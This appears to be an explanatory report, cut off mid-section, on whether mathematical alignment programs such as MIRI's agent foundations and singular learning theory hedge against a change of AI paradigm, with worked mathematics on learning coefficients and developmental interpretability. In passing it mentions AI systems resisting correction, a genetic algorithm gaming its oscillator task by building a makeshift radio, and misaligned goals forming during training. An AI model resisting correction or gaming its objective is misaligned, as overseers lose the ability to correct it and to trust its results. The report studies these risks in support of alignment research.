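# Mathematical alignment programs aimed at deep learning: do they hedge or abandon the bet on a new AI paradigm?

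## The bet on a new AI paradigm and what would count as hedging it

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Its practitioners want a mathematical account of goal-directed minds that holds however engineers build them. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and most of it has little to do with the technology behind today's AI. Some of its defenders see this as an advantage because they think the AI systems that matter most may not resemble today's at all.

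A paradigm is the basic method by which an AI system gets its abilities. The present one, used for today's leading systems, is training large neural networks by gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as a guess at the next word. A loss function L measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the slope of L with respect to the parameters w and adjusts them slightly in the downhill direction, w → w − η∇L(w), where the small number η sets the length of the step. The network's abilities result from this training, and nobody writes them in by hand.

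Much alignment theory also uses the language of Bayesian probability. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data come in. After seeing data D, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis h's prior probability by the probability of D given h, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, p(h | D) ∝ p(D | h) p(h).

### A theory for almost any advanced AI

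Soares and Fallenstein (2014) put MIRI's research program in writing in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They described problems that they expected "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" to face, including how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it has no time to prove, and on what grounds it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They also considered human error, asking how to design a system that does not resist correction and how to get it to learn what its operators value.

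One example is the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor whose prior covers every computable environment and favors the simple ones. This predictor stands outside the environment and receives one bit of it at a time. A real machine is part of the world it predicts, so it need only consider worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein listed finding the right simplicity prior over such worlds as an open problem. The problem is equally open for neural networks and any other kind of reasoner.

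Soares and Fallenstein argued that this work could begin before powerful systems exist. In their view, confidence in such a system requires knowing precisely what problem it should solve and why that particular system will solve it. The second kind of knowledge must wait for a design, but the problem can be stated precisely beforehand. They used the example of chess, for which Claude Shannon described in 1950 an idealized player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but without the ideas of trees and backtracking a programmer would struggle to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could replace this kind of understanding. They cited a genetic algorithm which, set to produce an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

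Soares and Fallenstein claimed that the theory would hold under any paradigm, including the present one, so none of this is a prediction of a new paradigm. They conceded that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant. By 2016, however, MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI at all unless the field developed new paradigms with better theoretical grounding than machine learning, and it chose its research partly in the hope of inspiring them.

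The discontinuity bet is that decisive AI will come from a different paradigm, so the useful work is theory that doesn't depend on today's methods. A researcher can make this bet as a forecast, or can believe only that a *controllable* AI would need a different paradigm and try to bring one about. A researcher with the second view may still expect the first dangerous systems to be neural networks, in which case the theory would apply to a kind of AI that nobody had built.

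### The case that AI may need no new ideas

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued an opposing case in November 2016. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human breadth, "prosaic" if it arrives through known learning algorithms and a great deal of computation, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of this was more than 10 percent, and he designed his argument not to need a much higher probability.

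Part of the argument was that, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that require their designers to understand thinking. Another part was that if powerful AI came soon, it was more likely to be prosaic, and alignment research done now would also be more valuable. Christiano guessed that AI arriving within fifteen years, rather than later, might make an hour of such research ten times as valuable.

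He also answered the complaint that nobody can align a system whose details are unknown. In the worst case, each possible architecture needs a completely different alignment method. If the most likely architecture has probability p, a researcher who works on that one has a chance p of having picked correctly, so knowing the right architecture in advance could speed up the research by a factor of at most 1/p. If p is one quarter, not knowing slows the research by at most a factor of four, which is a lot but no reason to wait.

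Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that calling it infeasible is a claim about every method anyone might devise, and that no existing argument was nearly rigorous enough to support it. If the claim were true, he thought the world should find out early, because preventing a catastrophe would then depend on coordination between AI developers.

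Christiano expected whatever AGI people eventually build to share many techniques with the prosaic kind. He thought a concrete present-day model was among the best things to work on, even for someone certain that at least one qualitative change lay ahead. If he was right, some work on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) is already a hedge. But his argument relies on the two kinds of AGI being similar, and similarity comes in degrees, so how much carries over has to be judged separately for each result.

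### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI, published an assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He took the phrase to mean a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. He agreed with much of the motivation. He thought that existing formalisms were unsatisfying in the ways MIRI had pointed out, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that builders had good reason to worry if they lacked a description of their system that justified confidence in it.

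He doubted whether this research would supply that description. He gave about a 20 percent chance that the work would significantly help the people who first build advanced AI, if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent after accounting for the alternatives, chiefly training AI to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve.

Dewey was concerned by the lack of a track record. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or repair a fault in one. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and acts in an unknown computable environment, was very close to MIRI's style of work and did not seem to have been useful in this way. The concepts theorists use to describe an ideal reasoner might also differ so much from those that best describe a working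 system that the connection between them, even if it existed in principle, would have no practical use. Few AI researchers had taken up the work, including the academics Open Philanthropy had asked to review MIRI's papers, although Dewey granted that this was partly due to poor communication.

Soares answered that theory helps engineers in another way. He said AIXI had added little because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought better comparisons were Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose concepts designers use to judge which tools fit a problem and whether there has been progress on it. He also compared early design errors in AI to the decision in the early 1970s to end text strings in the C programming language with a null character, which still causes security holes. His examples show that general theory can reach working systems, but they are famous successes picked after the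 fact. They leave open how often this kind of theory finds no application, which Dewey was trying to estimate.

Much of the credence Dewey retained came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like today's. His criticism makes the discontinuity bet explicit, because he expected MIRI's theory to be worth less if AI changed less. He still wanted some of the work to continue, since hardly anyone else would fund or do it. The discussion in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* makes the same point in investment terms, that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. A field can hedge in this way by funding several one-sided bets at once, but any one of those programs is not necessarily a hedge on its own.

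### A jump is not a new paradigm

Arguments about the bet often conflate two kinds of surprise, a capability jump and a change of paradigm. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, and it can happen within one paradigm. The standard example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which went within months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals in standard play to dominating the best. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* attributes this to contemporary techniques meeting surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to a task that people find very hard, rather than to any large conceptual advance.

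MIRI's staff sensibly treated a dramatic jump as evidence against the need for a new paradigm, whereas someone who confused the two ideas would conclude nearly the opposite. The staff lowered their estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs separated existing AI from human-level performance in other areas. They also came to expect AGI somewhat sooner and gave more weight to scenarios in which it shares features with present-day machine learning.

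A new paradigm can also arrive without a jump in any measure of ability, because a new method may begin well behind the old one and overtake it gradually. An argument that AI will improve abruptly therefore does not by itself support the discontinuity bet. A jump could still make evidence from weaker models unreliable, because a regularity that researchers have checked on networks below the jump may fail above it. This problem affects theories of deep learning as much as other approaches.

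### How the work ended at MIRI

MIRI had meanwhile tried its own hedge, a second agenda called Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems (Taylor et al., 2016), which was to run in parallel with the first. A reply in the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes the scenario behind it as a pessimistic one, in which little time remains before AGI and the underlying technology is not much more principled than deep learning. The agenda contained eight theoretical problems about systems substantially similar to current ones, according to *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a personal statement by a researcher who had left the project. MIRI later cut back this work because it had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

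*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) dates MIRI's focus on agent foundations to 2013 and its turn to new, engineering-heavy research directions to 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares had declared the newer research largely a failure. After the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some at MIRI found it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In 2023, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

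The Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but explained that AI had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the team's original sponsors, had grown pessimistic that this type of research would yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered redirecting the team or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and said he would mainly continue the same research. He and Garrabrant have since joined a new agent foundations team at the research organization Resolution, which Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, places in the tradition of the old one.

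MIRI's stated reason is short timelines, not a finding that the theory was wrong or that neural networks will remain the paradigm. But as MIRI's strategists noted in 2017, the sooner AGI comes, the more likely it is to resemble existing systems. Short timelines therefore hurt the original bet in two ways, by leaving less time to finish the theory and by making the theory less likely to apply to the AGI that gets built.

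### Hedge and abandonment

Several research programs keep the mathematical ambition of agent foundations but differ widely in how closely they connect with deep learning. This report calls work a hedge if it keeps substantial value whether or not the paradigm changes, and an abandonment of the bet if its value depends on the present paradigm continuing. Neither term implies praise or blame, or describes a researcher's motives.

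A hedge can have a lower expected value than either the original bet or abandoning it. Let q be the probability that the paradigm changes before decisive AI arrives, and let V₁ and V₀ be the value of a program if it does change and if it does not. The program's expected value is qV₁ + (1 − q)V₀. The original bet has a large V₁ and a small V₀, abandonment has the reverse, and a hedge has moderate values for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is one half, that the pure bet and pure abandonment are each worth 10 in their favorable case and nothing otherwise, and that a hedge is worth 4 in either case. The hedge then has an expected value of 4, compared with 5 for each of the others, but it is the only one sure to be of some use. A program that hedges is therefore not automatically the best one to fund, and a program that has abandoned the bet may be an excellent use of money for anyone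 who thinks q is low.

"The paradigm changes" also covers very different events. A successor method might still adjust parameters to reduce a loss and dispense only with gradient descent, or it might contain nothing that corresponds to a parameter. A result can survive the milder change and not the more drastic one. Four questions help to place a program:

1. What object are its theorems about? A theorem may concern a function with adjustable parameters, a learning process, an agent's behavior or the environment, and each of these could outlast neural networks to a different extent.
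2. Which premises mention neural networks? The unstated premises count as well, because a theorem that never names networks may still assume something that only networks satisfy, or that real networks violate.
3. What have researchers checked on real networks? It matters whether they tested the theorem itself or a looser idea that the theorem inspired, and how far their networks were from the systems that companies deploy.
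4. What survives a change of paradigm? The mathematics may remain true while the measuring instruments stop working and the accumulated findings become a record of an obsolete technology.

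## Singular learning theory: why degenerate solutions are favored

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning that the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed over about two decades. It covers models in which many parameter settings give the same function, as happens in neural networks. Its main theorem shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on settings that fit the data well and are degenerate, meaning that many nearby settings do almost as well. Watanabe proved the core results, but their implications for modern deep learning are still speculative, as *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* states at the outset.

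Alignment researchers took up the theory to understand inductive bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example and still behave differently in a new situation. Inductive bias determines which one training is likely to produce, so a mathematical account of it could help predict what a trained system will do.

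### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models, gives a model with d parameters the score nL + (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points, L is the lowest average loss the model achieves on them, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it reduces the total loss, nL, by more than ½ log n.

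This rule holds for regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if it meets two conditions, and as singular otherwise. Different parameter settings must always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, must be positive definite everywhere.

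Neural networks fail both conditions. Many of them use the ReLU neuron, which outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise outputs the input itself. Doubling the weights that lead into such a neuron (including its constant term) and halving those that lead out doesn't change the network's function. If the outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function. Rescaling gives each neuron one direction in which its weights can change without changing the function, but a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero has as many such directions as it has incoming weights. The number of parameters that matter therefore varies from place to place within the same network, so no single corrected count can replace d.

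Even a two-layer network with one weight per layer, f(x) = w₂w₁x, shows the problem. Its two parameters determine only one slope, w₁w₂. If the correct slope is 2, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 2 is a perfect solution. If the correct slope is 0, the perfect solutions form the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin.

Statisticians often refine the parameter count with the logarithm of the determinant of the loss's second-derivative matrix, which measures curvature around the minimum. But the loss is flat along a line of perfect solutions, so the determinant there is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

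### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced the count with a measurement of volume. Let K(w) be the excess loss at w, meaning its expected loss on fresh data minus the lowest expected loss that any setting achieves. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks toward zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and its multiplicity m is a positive whole number. So λ is the exponent with which the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), which means that it takes λ more bits of information to specify the parameters to within half the error. A solution with a low λ needs little precision and is simple in that sense. In a regular model λ is d/2, the classical measure.

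Three small cases show how this works:

- K = w². The condition w² < ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, the value for one ordinary parameter.
- K = w⁴. The interval now has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 it is 0.2 long, compared with 0.02 for w².
- K = w₁²w₂². Up to a constant factor, this is the two-weight network with a correct slope of zero. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the near-optimal set has area 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the one factor of log(1/ε) gives m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, whereas a single line of solutions (K = w₁²) would have an area of only 0.04. The extra volume comes from the crossing.

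Real losses rarely have such a convenient form, but a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees coordinates u in which K is locally a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d) and the change of coordinates stretches volume in proportion to u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. In the three cases above, K already has this form in the original coordinates, so every h is zero.

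Watanabe's λ describes the parameter space as a whole. Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient (LLC) by measuring the volume only in a small ball around one local minimum w*, so that each trained solution has its own λ(w*). A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, whereas merely rescaling a network's weights can alter curvature-based measures of flatness.

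Exact values of λ are known for very few networks. The main result is Aoyagi's 2024 formula for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. When Lau and colleagues evaluated it for randomly drawn networks, λ fell as the networks became deeper, even though the parameter count rose. For three-layer networks with smoother, more realistic neurons, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound. Degeneracy doesn't always make much difference to λ. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) found that at special points of polynomial networks where one might expect λ to drop, it is still half the number of parameters left after subtracting the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

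### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner compares regions of parameter space by their posterior probability. For a region W this is proportional to

Z_n(W) = ∫_W exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where L_n(w) is the average loss on the n training examples (the average negative log probability that the model gives them) and φ(w) is the prior density. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, so a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. Watanabe showed that for large n

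F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where w* is the best setting in the region, or the most degenerate of the best if several tie, and λ and m are its learning coefficient and multiplicity. The terms that the formula leaves out stay bounded as n grows.

The last two terms follow from the volume law. After n examples, a setting whose excess loss K is well above 1/n has lost nearly all its weight, because exp(−nK) is tiny. The remaining settings fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant.

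Now suppose that region A contains a simple solution and region B a more accurate one. The solution in A costs 0.01 more loss per example, and its λ is lower by 5. If the multiplicities are equal,

F_A − F_B ≈ 0.01n − 5 log n.

At n = 1,000 the difference is 10 − 34.5 = −24.5, and the posterior gives A more than 40 billion times as much weight as B. The two regions have equal weight when n/log n = 500, near n = 4,170. By n = 10,000 the difference is 100 − 46 = 54, and B has almost all the weight. This abrupt move from one kind of solution to another is a Bayesian phase transition. Because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, the more accurate solution always ends up with almost all the weight as n increases. The learning coefficient has a lasting effect only on the choice between solutions with the same loss, the case that *Patterning* (2026) discusses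 as "internal model selection".

The crossing point is approximate because the calculation omits constants, including the effects of the prior and of each region's size. If the regions' constants differed by 5, the switch would shift by nearly 600 examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the more serious possibility that, in a system with as many dimensions as a neural network, the error at a finite n is very large, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The exact formula also requires an exact singularity, whereas a real network's loss might be only nearly flat.

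The learning coefficient λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, under the theory's assumptions, the expected generalization error is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. A huge model can therefore generalize better than its parameter count would suggest. For example, a singular model with a million parameters and a λ of 1,000 would generalize about as well as a regular model with 2,000 parameters.

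### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic trained network, so researchers estimate it. The method of Lau and colleagues perturbs the trained parameters at random and records how far the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained parameters w*, which should lie at or near a local minimum of the loss.
2. Set β, the "inverse temperature", to 1/log n. This weakens the influence of the data, so the samples spread further than they would under the ordinary posterior.
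3. Pick a small random batch of training examples and compute the gradient of its average loss, ∇L_B(w).
4. Update the parameters by w → w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. Here η is the step size, the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate, and the term with γ acts as a spring that pulls w back toward w*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, discard the early part of the run, and average the loss over the rest. Lau and colleagues kept only the last 10 percent.
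6. Compute the estimate, nβ × (average loss − loss at w*).

The update in step 4 is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The case K = w² shows why the estimate works. If the spring is weak, the sampler visits w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²), and under that bell curve w² averages 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ. For K = w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

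The sampler needs careful tuning. If the steps are too small or the run is too short, the samples don't spread out far enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the calculation becomes unstable, and the estimate comes out too high or the run fails. The estimate can even be negative if w* is not near a minimum or if the sampler moves into a region of lower loss. A stiffer spring prevents such moves, but one that is too stiff overwhelms the signal from the loss. The theory is also incomplete, because Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the version with a spring recovers the true LLC for suitable values of γ.

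LLC estimates can be checked on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true value. Lau and colleagues ran 545 experiments on randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely tracked the true values. They then applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody knows its true value, so only comparisons between training runs are informative. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step into the next) were all associated with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images.

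*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a form of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter. Its success is puzzling because proofs that SGLD samples correctly usually require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that. The paper leaves open why local sampling works anyway.

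Networks are harder to measure in the middle of training because they may not be near a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, showed that the usual estimate is negative on a perfectly even slope, which has no curvature. An alternative is to measure how much the loss varies between samples, which requires no baseline at w*, but calculating the loss on small batches adds noise. In small networks learning to recognize handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the raw variance after 40 passes through the training data. Once Cai subtracted it, the variance dipped and then rose in all five training runs, whereas the raw variance had kept falling from the 40th pass to the 100th. How researchers handle noise can thus change the apparent course of training, which is a problem for anyone who uses such curves to find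 stages in the development of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and then classify new images well, even though it could represent many functions that fit the training images and fail on new ones. SLT's apparent explanation is that the posterior concentrates where λ is low, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalize. Skalse objected to the second step because how λ relates to a function's simplicity depends on how the model's parameters encode functions, which the general theory does not specify.

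His counterexample was a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. Its parameters contain redundancies, placed so that a complicated solution such as x⁴ has a lower λ than a simpler one. Lau and colleagues answered him directly and constructed an even plainer example. Let w run from 0 to 1, and let

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the output differs from the lookup table by an amount proportional to w⁸. The squared error is then proportional to w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. Near w = 1 the difference from f₁ is proportional to 1 − w, so λ = 1/2. If both functions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner with this model will come to favor the lookup table. Lau and colleagues agreed that it would be tautological to explain the simplicity bias of neural networks by a bias toward low LLC alone. They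 found the example contrived, however, and suspected that in real networks, whose parameters work more like source code than like tuning knobs, the two kinds of simplicity may be connected.

Skalse also argued that the theory addresses the wrong regime. Classical results already guarantee that any sufficiently well-behaved learner will generalize with unlimited data, so what needs explaining is generalization from limited data. Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, replied that whether a formula derived for large datasets works at a given dataset size is an empirical question. He said it had worked surprisingly well for small models on fairly small datasets, but he did not know whether it would remain useful for large language models.

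Murfet's most important reply split the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from open problems such as how Bayesian learning relates to gradient descent. The second is why neural networks generalize well on the data people care about. Murfet conceded that SLT does not answer this, and that any answer needs an ingredient specific to neural networks. Skalse said Murfet had stated the criticism better than Skalse himself could have. Both expected SLT to be more useful for understanding sudden changes during training.

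Other participants in the discussion tried to supply the missing explanation. One pointed out that if a narrow network generated the data, a wider network trained on them has spare neurons, so its perfect solutions are more degenerate. Wide networks would then learn the output of narrow ones more easily. Skalse answered that this assumes the real world resembles the output of small networks, which is what needs explaining. Another reply pointed to symmetries that exist only in part of the parameter space. When two neighboring straight pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the function, so the parameters of a simpler function have extra freedom. The redundancies in Skalse's polynomial, by contrast, are the same everywhere. Skalse thought this reply was probably right about neural networks, but noted that it depends on how one parameterizes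 the functions.

Skalse preferred an explanation based on the map from parameters to functions. In neural networks, he argued, randomly chosen parameters are exponentially more likely to give a function with a short description, and training resembles random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. A reply in the thread found a similar gap in this account. Under any simple map from parameters to functions, very complex functions take up little of the parameter space. This holds for polynomial fitting as well as for neural networks, so the argument does not show why neural networks generalize better than other models. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, considered Skalse's approach part of the theory of singular models and saw no obstacle to studying how it relates to the learning coefficient.

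Skalse's criticism refutes the claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalize. It is a much weaker objection to using the LLC as a measurement, since researchers can use it to detect a change in a network's structure whether or not a low value means a simple function.

### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, which spreads probability over all parameter settings. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path using small random batches of data. Skalse did not consider this difference a serious problem, because he thought SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet thought the two probably differ more than Skalse believed. Another participant noted that small networks learning modular addition ("clock arithmetic") sometimes memorize the answers even though a general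 solution is available, and argued that explaining this requires treating SGD and Bayesian sampling as very different processes.

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference do share some mathematics. SGLD is gradient descent with Gaussian noise, and under suitable conditions it samples from a Bayesian posterior. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asked how such a process moves once it has reached zero training loss, where it could in principle move freely among zero-loss solutions.

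One of Larsson's examples is the loss x₁⁴x₂², whose perfect solutions form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the LLC is 1/4 along the line x₁ = 0 and 1/2 along the line x₂ = 0. Suppose the process starts on the second line. Noise keeps knocking it slightly off the line, and the slope of the loss pushes it back. The loss rises more steeply on either side of the line further from the crossing, so these pushes also move the process toward the crossing, with an average drift of −2/x₁ that grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. When the process reaches the crossing, it moves onto the line with the lower LLC and stays there. With the loss x₁²x₂², the two lines are equally degenerate, and the process stops at the crossing, where the multiplicity is 2.

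Larsson reached these conclusions by a heuristic argument. For general losses, he proved results that point to the same drift toward more degenerate solutions, but he did not prove that the training process converges to the motion he describes. He assumed that noise is equally strong in every direction, which may not be true of real SGD. He also studied the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns expected loss and growing amounts of data.

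This work bears on another of Skalse's objections. He gave an example with two parameters in which a random walk spends most of its time away from the most singular point, although the theory might suggest otherwise. The loss in his example is not analytic, which means that near some points it does not equal any convergent power series. He acknowledged that an analytic approximation would be flatter near the singular point and could trap the walk there. Larsson's results require an analytic loss, and he wrote that networks with non-analytic neurons would need a separate theory. These include ReLU networks, because the ReLU function has a sharp corner at zero.

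Most of the evidence that SGD favors degenerate solutions therefore comes from experiments. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages in SGD training as conjectural. Researchers who track the LLC during training usually assume less. At each checkpoint, they consider a hypothetical Bayesian learner restricted to parameters near the current ones. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls this the "local Bayesian model". The resulting estimate describes the landscape around the point SGD has reached, but cannot by itself explain why SGD went there.

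### What the theory assumes about neural networks

None of the premises of Watanabe's free energy formula mentions neural networks. In the version that Lau and colleagues use, the premises are:

- The model gives the data a probability for each setting of finitely many continuous parameters, which range over a bounded, closed region.
- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
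- The prior gives positive density to the neighborhood of the best settings.
- The log probability of the data is an analytic function of the parameters.
- All the best settings give the same distribution, and the random variation in the log probability of the data stays under control near them. Both parts hold automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly.
- The learner updates by Bayes' rule.

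These conditions are sufficient, and theorists can often relax them. They also cover many models besides neural networks. Researchers have calculated or bounded learning coefficients for Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as a blend of bell curves, and for hidden Markov models, which describe sequences produced by an unseen state that changes over time. The estimator isn't specific to neural networks either, since SGLD needs only a loss with a usable gradient.

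The argument depends on neural networks in three places. The first is that they are singular, which follows from their symmetries and redundant neurons. The second is any particular value of λ, such as those in Aoyagi's formula, since it depends on the architecture and the function the network has to learn. The third is the proposed connection between a low LLC and a simple function, which nobody has proved in general. The claim that training finds solutions with a low LLC is specific to gradient descent and its noise, and would need new support for any other way of adjusting parameters.

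The theory's conditions also fit real networks imperfectly. ReLU networks violate the analyticity condition, although analytic functions can approximate them. Lau and colleagues are unsure how reasonable the condition on random variation is for real data.

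## Developmental interpretability: the theory tested on transformers

Developmental interpretability uses quantities from SLT to study how structure forms in a neural network during training. Most interpretability research tries to work out which computations a finished network performs. In 2023, Murfet and others from the SLT and alignment communities proposed studying the network as it develops instead, much as a biologist studies an embryo to understand the adult animal.

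They claimed that much of a network's structure forms in distinct stages, that quantities such as the local learning coefficient can detect those stages, and that detecting them would let people intervene. At the least, evaluators would know when and where to look for something new. At best, developers could stop or redirect training before a dangerous capability or a misaligned goal had formed. Timaeus, a research organization founded in October 2023 that has since merged into Resolution, took up the program. Its founders conceded that nobody knew how common such stages were, or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

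### Sudden learning without a phase transition

During training, a network's loss often stays level for a while, drops quickly and levels off again. Machine learning researchers tend to call any such S-shaped curve a phase transition. In SLT, the term refers only to an abrupt shift in the posterior as data accumulate, which a loss curve alone cannot establish.

The network with two weights shows why. Suppose the correct slope is 2, the loss is ½(2 − w₁w₂)², and both weights start at 0.001. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the network's slope s = w₁w₂ changes at the rate

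ds/dt = 2s(2 − s).

The slope takes about 3.1 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value, then only 1.1 more to reach nine tenths. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both move slowly while they are small and speed up as they grow. The data and the loss function stay the same throughout, and the S-curve comes only from multiplying the two weights. One critic of the 2023 proposal suspected that well-known S-curves in language models had a similar cause.

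The program's researchers answered with the free energy formula. If training moves to a solution with a lower loss but a higher LLC, the posterior makes the same switch at some dataset size, so a Bayesian transition underlies the one seen in training. If the new solution also has a lower LLC, its free energy is lower at every dataset size and the posterior doesn't switch. Researchers can check which case holds by estimating the LLC before and after a sudden change. They had done this in a toy model by 2023, and they acknowledged that the question was still open for realistic networks.

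Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a separate program to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting in alignment because it applied a powerful mathematical tool directly to deep learning. But she doubted that phase transitions should be central. She thought explaining generalization was a more important goal, and that SLT might achieve it whether or not networks learn in jumps. She also wanted a closer look at how transitions in gradient descent differ from those of the posterior, and thought SLT was missing key pieces. If researchers found them, she expected SLT to become the theory of deep learning, and perhaps of learning in general.

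A reply in the same discussion argued that transitions matter for safety because they come without warning, whereas between them a network changes slowly enough for people to see where it is heading. This is a good reason to look for sudden changes, but it also applies to those that are not phase transitions in SLT's sense. The program later moved some way toward Kosoy's view. Its main experiments since 2025 measure how a trained network responds to changes in its data, which doesn't require a transition. Experiments have also produced evidence on her question about gradient descent, but there is still no theorem that answers it.

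### Stages in small transformers

The program's most studied network is a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. It has two layers with eight attention heads each. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the position where the network predicts the next token.

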